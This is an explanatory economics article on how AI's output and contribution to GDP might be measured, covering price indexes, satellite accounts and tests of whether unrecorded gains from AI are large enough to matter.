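AI companies rarely sell the training of a model, so there is no market price to track. Korinek and McKelvey use an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing needed to train a model of a given performance falls by about two-thirds a year. Combined with the growth in computing, this decline means the output of training rose almost ninefold. With training and answers weighted equally, total AI output grew about 24-fold in a year.

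### What "AI GDP" measures

Korinek and McKelvey then ask how large the AI sector would be if it were a country. They imagine an island that contains all the AI data centres and research labs, and that buys its electricity and labour from the mainland. The island's GDP is what it produces minus what it buys. In billions of dollars, the calculation for 2025 is

training 110 + AI services 164 − electricity 12 − labour 11 = 251

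The island imports its chips from the mainland and installs them as investment, so the import and the investment cancel out. Building a data centre therefore adds nothing to "AI GDP" until the centre starts operating, whereas ordinary GDP rises during construction.

The result, roughly $250 billion, is similar to the revenue of American passenger airlines and equals about 0.8 percent of US GDP. Not all of it was revenue, because the $164 billion for AI services is the cost of the computing plus an assumed markup of 50 percent, and so includes free use. Consumers worldwide paid only about $14 billion for generative AI in 2025, so most of the $164 billion must be sales to businesses, free use and AI that companies run in their own products.

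| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
| "AI GDP" at each year's prices | $42 billion | $102 billion | $251 billion |
| "AI GDP" at 2023 prices | $42 billion | $1.1 trillion | $31 trillion |

The last figure in the table, $31 trillion, is larger than the whole American economy. It is what the AI output of 2025 would have cost at 2023 prices, which were hundreds of times higher for the same answers. People would have bought very little of it at those prices, so the figure isn't a sensible measure of what AI contributes, even though it follows correctly from the index.

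Korinek and McKelvey compare this pattern with that of computer chips, whose output grew enormously for decades while their share of GDP stayed modest, because each generation offered the same performance at a much lower price. Byrne and colleagues (2018) found that official price indexes had substantially understated how fast chip prices fell.

### How much could reach real GDP

Korinek and McKelvey calculate that the quality improvements would have added at most 2 percentage points to US real GDP growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025. The 2025 figure is twice the economy's normal growth rate. They don't claim that errors in measuring AI affect the headline figures much today, but they think AI could eventually differ from earlier cases because it can replace workers.

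The upper limit assumes that every improvement in AI passes directly into final goods and services, which is unlikely because most AI services are intermediate inputs. The software company, for example, pays $25 for access to a model and sells a program for $100. Suppose that a year later it sells an identical program for $100, but its $25 now buys 16 times as much AI. At the first year's prices, the AI provider's output has risen from $25 to $400. The software company's inputs have risen by the same amount, so its value added has fallen from $75 to minus $300. The total is still $100, because the country still produced one program.

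In this case, a better price index for AI would move measured growth from the software company to the AI provider and leave real GDP unchanged. Real GDP rises only if the extra AI leads to more programs or better ones. If the programs get better, measuring that improvement depends on the price index for programs.

Training is different because the national accounts treat it as investment, which is part of final spending. The table separates training from the rest, assuming a US economy of $30 trillion in both years. AI's contribution to growth also depends heavily on which year's prices the calculation uses. AI was 0.34 percent of GDP in 2024 and its real output grew 27.6-fold, so at 2024 prices it added 0.34 × 26.6, or about 9 points. At 2025 prices, 2024 output was worth only $9 billion, and the increase to $251 billion is 0.8 percent of GDP. BEA's standard formula, the Fisher index, takes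 a geometric average of the two growth rates.

| Points added to real GDP growth in 2025 | All of "AI GDP" | Training only |
|---|---|---|
| At 2024 prices | 9.1 | 1.2 |
| At 2025 prices | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Fisher index | 4.9 | 0.75 |

Higher spending on AI would have added about 0.5 of the 4.9 points even if prices had not changed. The remaining 4.4 points are close to Korinek and McKelvey's upper limit of 4. Subtracting the effect of higher spending from the training figure leaves a little over half a point. This remainder is a better guide to what an improved price index could add under existing rules, apart from consumer subscriptions and exports. It is still too high if nine times as much training output is worth less than nine times as much to the companies that own the models.

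When price changes are small, the two sets of prices give nearly the same answer, and statisticians can ignore the choice between them. Here the answers differ by a factor of 11, so any single figure for AI's contribution to real growth depends on the averaging formula as well as the data.

### Benchmark scores and what users gain

The index measures quality by benchmark scores, but a higher score may be worth little to a particular user. Conversable Economist points out that extra speed and power could matter a lot up to some level and much less beyond it. Someone who uses a chatbot to write party invitations was probably satisfied with the models of 2024, and saves almost nothing when the already tiny cost of an invitation falls to a sixteenth. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge this gap between benchmark scores and value to users, and add that people often use powerful models for simple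 tasks.

The index also uses the price of the cheapest model in each tier, but many businesses pay more for a model from a well-known company because they care about speed, reliability or privacy, which benchmark scores leave out. If few customers buy the cheapest model, the price that typical customers pay may have fallen more slowly than the index. The index covers only the price of the text that users send, so it matches the overall price decline only if the price of the model's answers has fallen equally fast.

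Other features of the method could make the index fall too slowly. A new top tier enters the calculation only in the month after it appears, so the index misses the gain from a model that can do something no earlier model could. Mobile phones posed the same problem, and for AI the missed gain may be the larger part of the total. The correction for longer answers could also be too strong, since a longer answer is sometimes a better one. Without the correction, the quantity of AI services in 2025 would have grown about 85-fold instead of 39-fold.

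Korinek and McKelvey estimate spending from the cost of computing but take their price index from what customers pay. This works only if providers' profit margins stayed stable. If providers had cut their prices from 2 to 1.33 times cost, the method would overstate the growth of output by half. Though large by ordinary standards, that error would be small compared with a 16-fold change.

Nobody outside the companies has good data on how they divide computing between training models and running them, so Korinek and McKelvey assume an equal split. The assumption has little effect on the dollar total. "AI GDP" in 2025 would be about $229 billion if a quarter of the computing ran models and $273 billion if three-quarters did. The assumption matters much more for the growth of real output, which ranges from about 16-fold to 31-fold over the same two cases.

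Even the lowest of these figures is far above the growth of any other industry, so AI output is growing very fast whichever figure is used. The pace may not last. Carollo and colleagues report that memory chips have become more expensive, and the Federal Reserve (2026) describes the fastest kind of memory as an increasingly tight limit on larger models.

### The prices that AI users charge

If cheaper AI raises real GDP through the businesses that use it, those businesses should be raising their prices more slowly than others or selling better products. In *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) looked for slower price increases across 61 private industries by comparing AI-intensive industries with the rest, as they did in their study of productivity.

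In 2022 and 2023, prices rose an average of 2.3 percent a year in the AI-intensive industries and 5.6 percent in the others. After allowing for earlier differences between the two groups, Highfill and Samuels estimate that AI use was associated with price growth about 2 percentage points a year slower. Labour's share of costs fell in the AI-intensive industries, for workers with and without degrees, while the shares of capital and materials rose.

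They don't claim that AI caused any of this, and there are good reasons to doubt that it did. Food and energy prices surged in 2022, which affected farms, restaurants and transport companies much more than software publishers. The result held when they ranked industries by AI use in 2018 instead, but that hardly changes the groups. Few firms used AI in 2022, which also makes it hard to attribute this result, or their productivity result, to AI.

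The slower price growth is also not independent support for the faster TFP growth that Highfill and Samuels found earlier. They calculate an industry's price growth as

output price growth = contribution of input prices − TFP growth

When measured TFP grows faster and input prices don't change, output prices grow more slowly by definition. Only the smaller contribution of labour and materials prices adds new information. They conclude that economists need data on what each industry spends on AI and an AI price index that holds quality constant. With those, researchers could study the effect of AI directly instead of comparing industries that differ in many other ways.

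### Satellite accounts and the official plans

Korinek and McKelvey suggest that their figures for spending and computing could become part of a satellite account for AI, which would leave headline GDP unchanged. An account based on computing rather than sales would include free use.

BEA already publishes satellite accounts for other subjects. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) reports figures from two of these accounts: the marine economy made up 1.8 percent of GDP in 2022 and the digital economy 10 percent. These shares can't be added together because the same product can appear in more than one account. Software for AI, for example, would belong in both an AI account and the digital one.

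To make a satellite account, BEA decides which products belong to the subject, estimates what share of each product category is relevant, and then uses its tables of purchases between industries to calculate output, jobs, pay and the contribution to GDP. Each step is harder for AI than for boats. Economists can reasonably disagree about whether building a data centre is part of producing AI, and including it would greatly change the size of the result.

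The second step requires outside data, because none of the categories contains only AI. Highfill and colleagues suggest using the financial reports of chip companies such as Nvidia, but those reports don't always separate American from foreign production. BEA could buy estimates from market research firms if it had the money. It could also count data scientists and people in related jobs in the software industry. That would give an upper limit, because these workers don't work only on AI. A new account often takes years to develop, and the money usually has to come from Congress or another agency.

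As a faster first step, Brookings proposes an index that combines surveys with AI companies' records to track AI use by industry and region. Changes to the national and satellite accounts would follow, with separate figures for AI capital, AI services, shifts in work and household time.

The United States has made some progress. In September 2025, BEA gave data centres their own category in its detailed tables of investment in buildings (BEA, 2025), so economists no longer have to estimate that spending from a broader total. The larger step will be the experimental statistics BEA promised for 2026, which Arora (2026) describes as covering data centre construction, algorithm development, energy use and other activities that produce AI.

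BEA listed no such release among its blog posts at the start of September. On 29 September, President Trump signed an executive order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch. After the order, BEA still described the statistics as a plan for 2026 but called their subject the "SI economy", so anyone looking for them will need to search for that term as well as for AI. Unless the statistics come with a price index that holds quality constant, they will measure the sector's output in dollars but not how fast its real output is growing.

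## Testing whether unrecorded gains are large enough to matter

People who believe that AI has already changed the economy a great deal often explain the modest official figures by arguing that GDP can't record most of the effect. The argument has four premises:

- People and firms gain a lot from AI.
- GDP leaves out most of what they gain.
- The gap between people's gains and GDP is widening faster than it did before AI. GDP has always left something out, so its growth rate has become more misleading only if the gap is widening faster.
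- The missing gain is of the kind that the claim describes. A hidden rise in productivity requires missing output from paid work, so a more pleasant evening at home doesn't qualify.

Economists tested the same argument about the internet a decade ago, and most of their methods also work for AI.

### The internet and the slowdown after 2004

US output per hour grew 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, but only 1.3 percent a year over the next decade. Smartphones, social networks and online video spread during the slow years. Some economists suggested that the statistics overstated the slowdown because they missed a lot of the value people were getting from services that cost them almost nothing.

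Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, worked out how much hidden output this explanation needed. Growth in output per hour across the whole economy had fallen by 0.324 percentage points a quarter. By late 2015, when GDP was running at $18.06 trillion a year, 43 quarters had passed, so the missing output was

$18.06 trillion × (1.00324⁴³ − 1) = $2.7 trillion

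or about $8,400 for every American. Syverson (2017) published a revised version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, and both versions conclude that errors of measurement are unlikely to explain the slowdown.

In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) corrected the official data for every error they could estimate. They used faster-falling prices for computers and software, added intangible investment that the accounts leave out, and allowed for better internet connections and online shopping. These corrections raised growth after 2004, but raised earlier growth by more, so the slowdown became slightly larger. One reason is that the United States made far fewer computers after 2004, so errors in computer prices affected its GDP less.

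The same reasoning applies to AI hardware. If the official price index for an imported server is too high, real investment and real imports are both too low by the same amount, so GDP is unaffected.

Byrne and colleagues also found that productivity had slowed in retail, wholesale trade and manufacturing, where statisticians measure output fairly well, so poor measurement was an unlikely cause of the slowdown. This is less reassuring about AI, because AI use is highest in information, finance and professional services. Byrne and colleagues class the last two as poorly measured, so statisticians could more easily miss a gain there than in manufacturing.

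They also treat personal use of free services as household production, which benefits people but doesn't make businesses produce more per hour. Free use at home can therefore support a claim that AI has made people better off, but not that it has raised productivity.

Another approach counts free services as household consumption, valued at what they cost to provide. Byrne and colleagues report that doing this for ad-funded entertainment and information would raise the level of US GDP by about 0.5 percent and its annual growth by less than 0.01 percentage points. The addition for AI would be smaller. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the computing used to run models cost about $110 billion in 2025, or less than 0.4 percent of GDP, and free users account for only part of that.

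### Syverson's tests, applied to AI

If unmeasured digital services explained the productivity slowdown, it should have been larger in countries that used more digital technology. Syverson found that growth in output per hour had slowed in 29 of 30 countries, with Spain the exception, and that average growth had fallen from 2.58 to 1.38 percent a year. The size of the slowdown was unrelated to the share of households with broadband. It was weakly related to the share of the economy that produced digital technology, but only when Ireland was included.

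The United States has no productivity slowdown for unrecorded AI gains to explain, since output per hour has grown faster since mid-2022 than it did in the 2010s. The nearest equivalent test is whether official growth is most disappointing where firms use AI most. In Syverson's paper for the Economic Innovation Group, sectors with more AI use tended to contribute more to the pickup in productivity growth. That is only mild evidence against unrecorded gains, because a sector could have both recorded and unrecorded gains, and free use at home wouldn't affect the comparison.

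A second check compares the missing output with the size of the industries responsible. Computer makers, the information sector and computer services produced 7.7 percent of US GDP in 2004. Their real output grew from $855 billion to about $1.4 trillion by 2015, in 2015 dollars. If they had also produced the missing $2.7 trillion, their output would have grown 4.8-fold instead of 1.6-fold, and output per worker would have risen 363 percent. For comparison, output per worker in durable-goods manufacturing, which stood out in the 1995–2004 boom, rose 83 percent. Syverson repeated the calculation with revenue, in case the gains appeared at firms that buy the technology. Real revenue would still have had to triple instead of rising 40 percent.

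AI passes this test much more easily. Korinek and McKelvey put the AI sector's contribution to the economy at about $250 billion in 2025. If the sector had also produced an unrecorded $300 billion, its true output would be 2.2 times the recorded figure. That is quite possible, since they estimate that the sector's quality-adjusted output grew more than 27-fold in a year. But a large hidden gain would have to be in the products of the firms that use AI, and the AI sector's growth can't show whether those products have improved.

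Comparing national income with spending provides another test. Statisticians use different data to add up incomes and spending, so gross domestic income (GDI) and GDP never match exactly. If companies were paying staff to make things they gave away, income might exceed spending. GDI did exceed GDP by an average of 0.4 percent a year from 2005 to 2014. But Syverson points out that the gap had opened in 1998, during the productivity boom, and was larger before the slowdown than after it. Employees' share of income also fell by 2.2 percentage points between 2004 and 2014, while the share going to profits rose.

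Recent figures don't show GDI growing much faster than GDP either. BEA reports that in the third quarter of 2026 real GDI grew at an annual rate of 4.4 percent and real GDP at 4.3 percent. The second-quarter rates were 2.3 and 2.2 percent, although BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) had put GDI growth at 2.6 percent two months earlier. In the third quarter of 2025, GDI grew by 2.4 percent and GDP by 4.4 percent (BEA 2026), the opposite of what the free-product explanation predicts.

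The income test is weak for free AI, though. A lab that pays $5 in wages to serve free users also makes $5 less profit, so the two cancel out in GDI. Free AI would open a gap between GDI and GDP only if statisticians recorded the wages and missed the loss.

Syverson's remaining test compares the missing output with estimates of the internet's value to its users. People need a paid connection to use free websites, so most researchers inferred the sites' value from what people would pay for broadband. Updated to 2015, these estimates ranged from $17 billion to $132 billion a year. A much larger estimate was based on the value of the time people spent online. Even under Syverson's generous assumptions, which valued all 10.8 hours of the average person's daily free time at the after-tax wage of $21.90 an hour, the internet's value had grown by $842 billion since 2004, less than a third of the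 missing output.

The broadband method doesn't work for AI because most users already had an internet connection. The survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues can replace it in Syverson's test, but someone first has to specify how large the hidden gain is supposed to be.

### A hidden 1 percent of GDP

Suppose someone claims that AI has produced unrecorded gains worth 1 percent of US GDP. GDP is about $30 trillion, so the gains would be $300 billion a year. That is about $2,600 for each of 115 million users, or $217 a month.

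In the March survey the average valuation was $124.50 a month, with every valuation above $500 counted as $500. About 12 percent of people refused $500. To raise the average to $217, those people would have to value AI at far more than the cap:

$500 + ($217 − $124.50) ÷ 0.12 = about $1,270 a month

A few people may value AI that highly, but many of them probably use it to earn money, and GDP already includes what their clients pay. For unrecorded gains to reach 5 percent of GDP, the same people would have to value AI at about $8,500 a month on average, more than most Americans earn.

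The hidden gain could also be saved time. At the official rate of $12.02 an hour for household work, a $300 billion gain would equal about 4.2 hours saved per user each week. That is nearly a quarter of the average American adult's unpaid work, much of which a chatbot can't do.

| Estimate | Dollars a year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden gain in the claim | $300 billion | 1 percent |
| Consumer surplus, using the average valuation | $172 billion | 0.57 percent |
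| Consumer surplus, using the median valuation | $16 billion | 0.05 percent |
| 100 million people saving ten minutes a week at home | $10–17 billion | 0.03–0.06 percent |
| Better price index for AI in 2025, upper limit | $1.2 trillion | 4 percent |
| Better price index for AI training only, 2025 | Over $150 billion | A little over 0.5 percent |

The claim is bigger than any of the estimates except the upper limit for a better price index, which is probably far too high. A hidden gain of 1 percent is possible, but it requires favourable assumptions about either the keenest users or the price index. A hidden gain of 5 percent would exceed even the upper limit for 2025.

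Adding the survey's 0.57 percent to the half a point from training would not show that the claim is about right, because the two figures measure different things. The survey total is a yearly amount that includes some work use already in GDP, while the training figure, which comes from a price index, is one year's growth in real output. GDP values every unit of a product at its market price, whereas the survey values AI at what each person would need to be paid to give it up. The sum would therefore value AI more generously than everything else in the economy.

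Adding the full price-index figure would also count some improvements twice. Suppose a woman pays $20 a month for a chatbot in both years. Because the chatbot improves, the most she would pay rises from $30 to $50, so her surplus rises from $10 to $30. A quality-adjusted price index records the same improvement as a price cut, which raises real consumption.

### Why only a change in the gap counts

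Ordinary goods are also worth more to people than they cost. A family would pay far more than its water bill to keep the taps running, and someone with pneumonia would pay far more than $10 for antibiotics. GDP has never included this surplus, so Syverson asked whether digital technology had created $8,400 of new surplus per person since 2004.

Nearly all of AI's surplus is new, since it was close to zero in 2022, but earlier technologies were also adding to the measurement gap. Byrne and colleagues note that video recorders and mobile phones entered the US consumer price index about a decade after they went on sale, when their prices had already fallen by about 80 percent. They also cite a time-based estimate by Brynjolfsson and Oh that free digital services added an average of $25.2 billion of new surplus a year from 2002 to 2011.

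That was a little under 0.2 percent of GDP each year. The survey's average valuation implies that AI has added surplus at almost the same rate since late 2022. The match is rough because the methods differ, but it suggests AI is widening the gap about as fast as free internet services did in the 2000s. If so, today's growth figures are no more misleading than those of the 2000s, unless the surplus from older services is still growing quickly.

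Surveys can also overstate the change when the alternatives to AI have become worse. Suppose a programmer would have needed $40 a month to give up searching the web in 2021. Fewer people now post answers online, so searching without AI is worth only $30 a month to him, while search and AI together are worth $55. He would need $25 to give up AI, but he is only $15 better off than in 2021.

### If AI replaces workers

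Korinek and McKelvey accept that past measurement errors were too small to explain the productivity slowdown, but they think AI could be different. Better computer chips made workers more productive, and free websites entertained people who had limited time to spend on them. The gains were limited in both cases because they depended on people. AI might do the work itself, which would weaken that limit.

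They are right that the limit could weaken, but AI that replaces workers would often be easier to see in GDP than AI that helps them. If a company sells reports written by AI instead of by staff, the sales still count toward GDP. Korinek and McKelvey themselves expect that once AI competes with human wages, its price will fall more slowly and its growth will raise GDP more directly.

Price indexes could miss gains in the work that AI takes over. Suppose a law firm sells 100 contracts at $500 each, or $50,000. With AI it sells 300 contracts at $100 each, or $30,000. An index based on the price of a contract falls by 80 percent, so real output triples. An index based on lawyers' hourly rates may not change, and real output then appears to fall by 40 percent. If this happened across many services, the unrecorded gain could be much larger than any the internet produced.

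The reassurance from the 2000s therefore applies fairly well to today's chatbots, because people still have to read, check and use the answers. It applies much less well to AI agents that finish whole jobs by themselves.

### Traces that a large hidden gain would leave

A gain of several percent of GDP would change what people pay, earn and do with their time, even if the output figures did not include it. The table lists six places to look for these changes, in the United States and elsewhere.

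| Where to look | What a large gain should do | What economists have found |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Firms that use AI raise prices more slowly | US prices rose about 2 points a year more slowly in AI-intensive industries in 2022–23, but the energy and food shock may explain it |
| Wages | Users earn more, unless employers keep the gain | No average effect above 2 percent in Denmark by the end of 2024 |
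| Profits | Profits grow faster at firms that use AI | Total US profits rose strongly in 2026, but the totals don't separate AI users from other firms |
| Tax receipts | Receipts grow faster than recorded income | Apparently no test yet |
| Time use | Users spend less time on chores and paperwork | Browsing records don't directly show any time saved |
| New firms | More people start businesses as AI lowers the cost | US business formation rose as the pandemic eased, before AI spread |

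BEA estimates that US corporate profits rose by $206 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after rising by $384 billion in the second, both at annual rates. High profits and wages are poor evidence of a hidden gain, because GDI already includes them. If AI raised either one sharply, that would show a large effect that the statistics already record. Wages and profits could point to a hidden gain only if the price indexes overstated inflation, which would make the real amounts too low even though the dollar amounts were right.

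Tax receipts come largely from the same wages, profits and sales, so they would miss free use too. Korinek and McKelvey worry instead about rich countries' dependence on taxing wages, since a finance ministry that relies on conventional statistics would have little warning if AI began to shrink the wage bill.

Prices and time use are the better places to look for gains that GDP misses, and time use offers the clearer test. With its planned AI questions, the American Time Use Survey could detect a saving of about 34 minutes a week. If an unrecorded gain worth 1 percent of GDP came from saved time, it would require a saving of 4.2 hours a week, which the survey should easily detect. The survey could miss a gain that came from better decisions.
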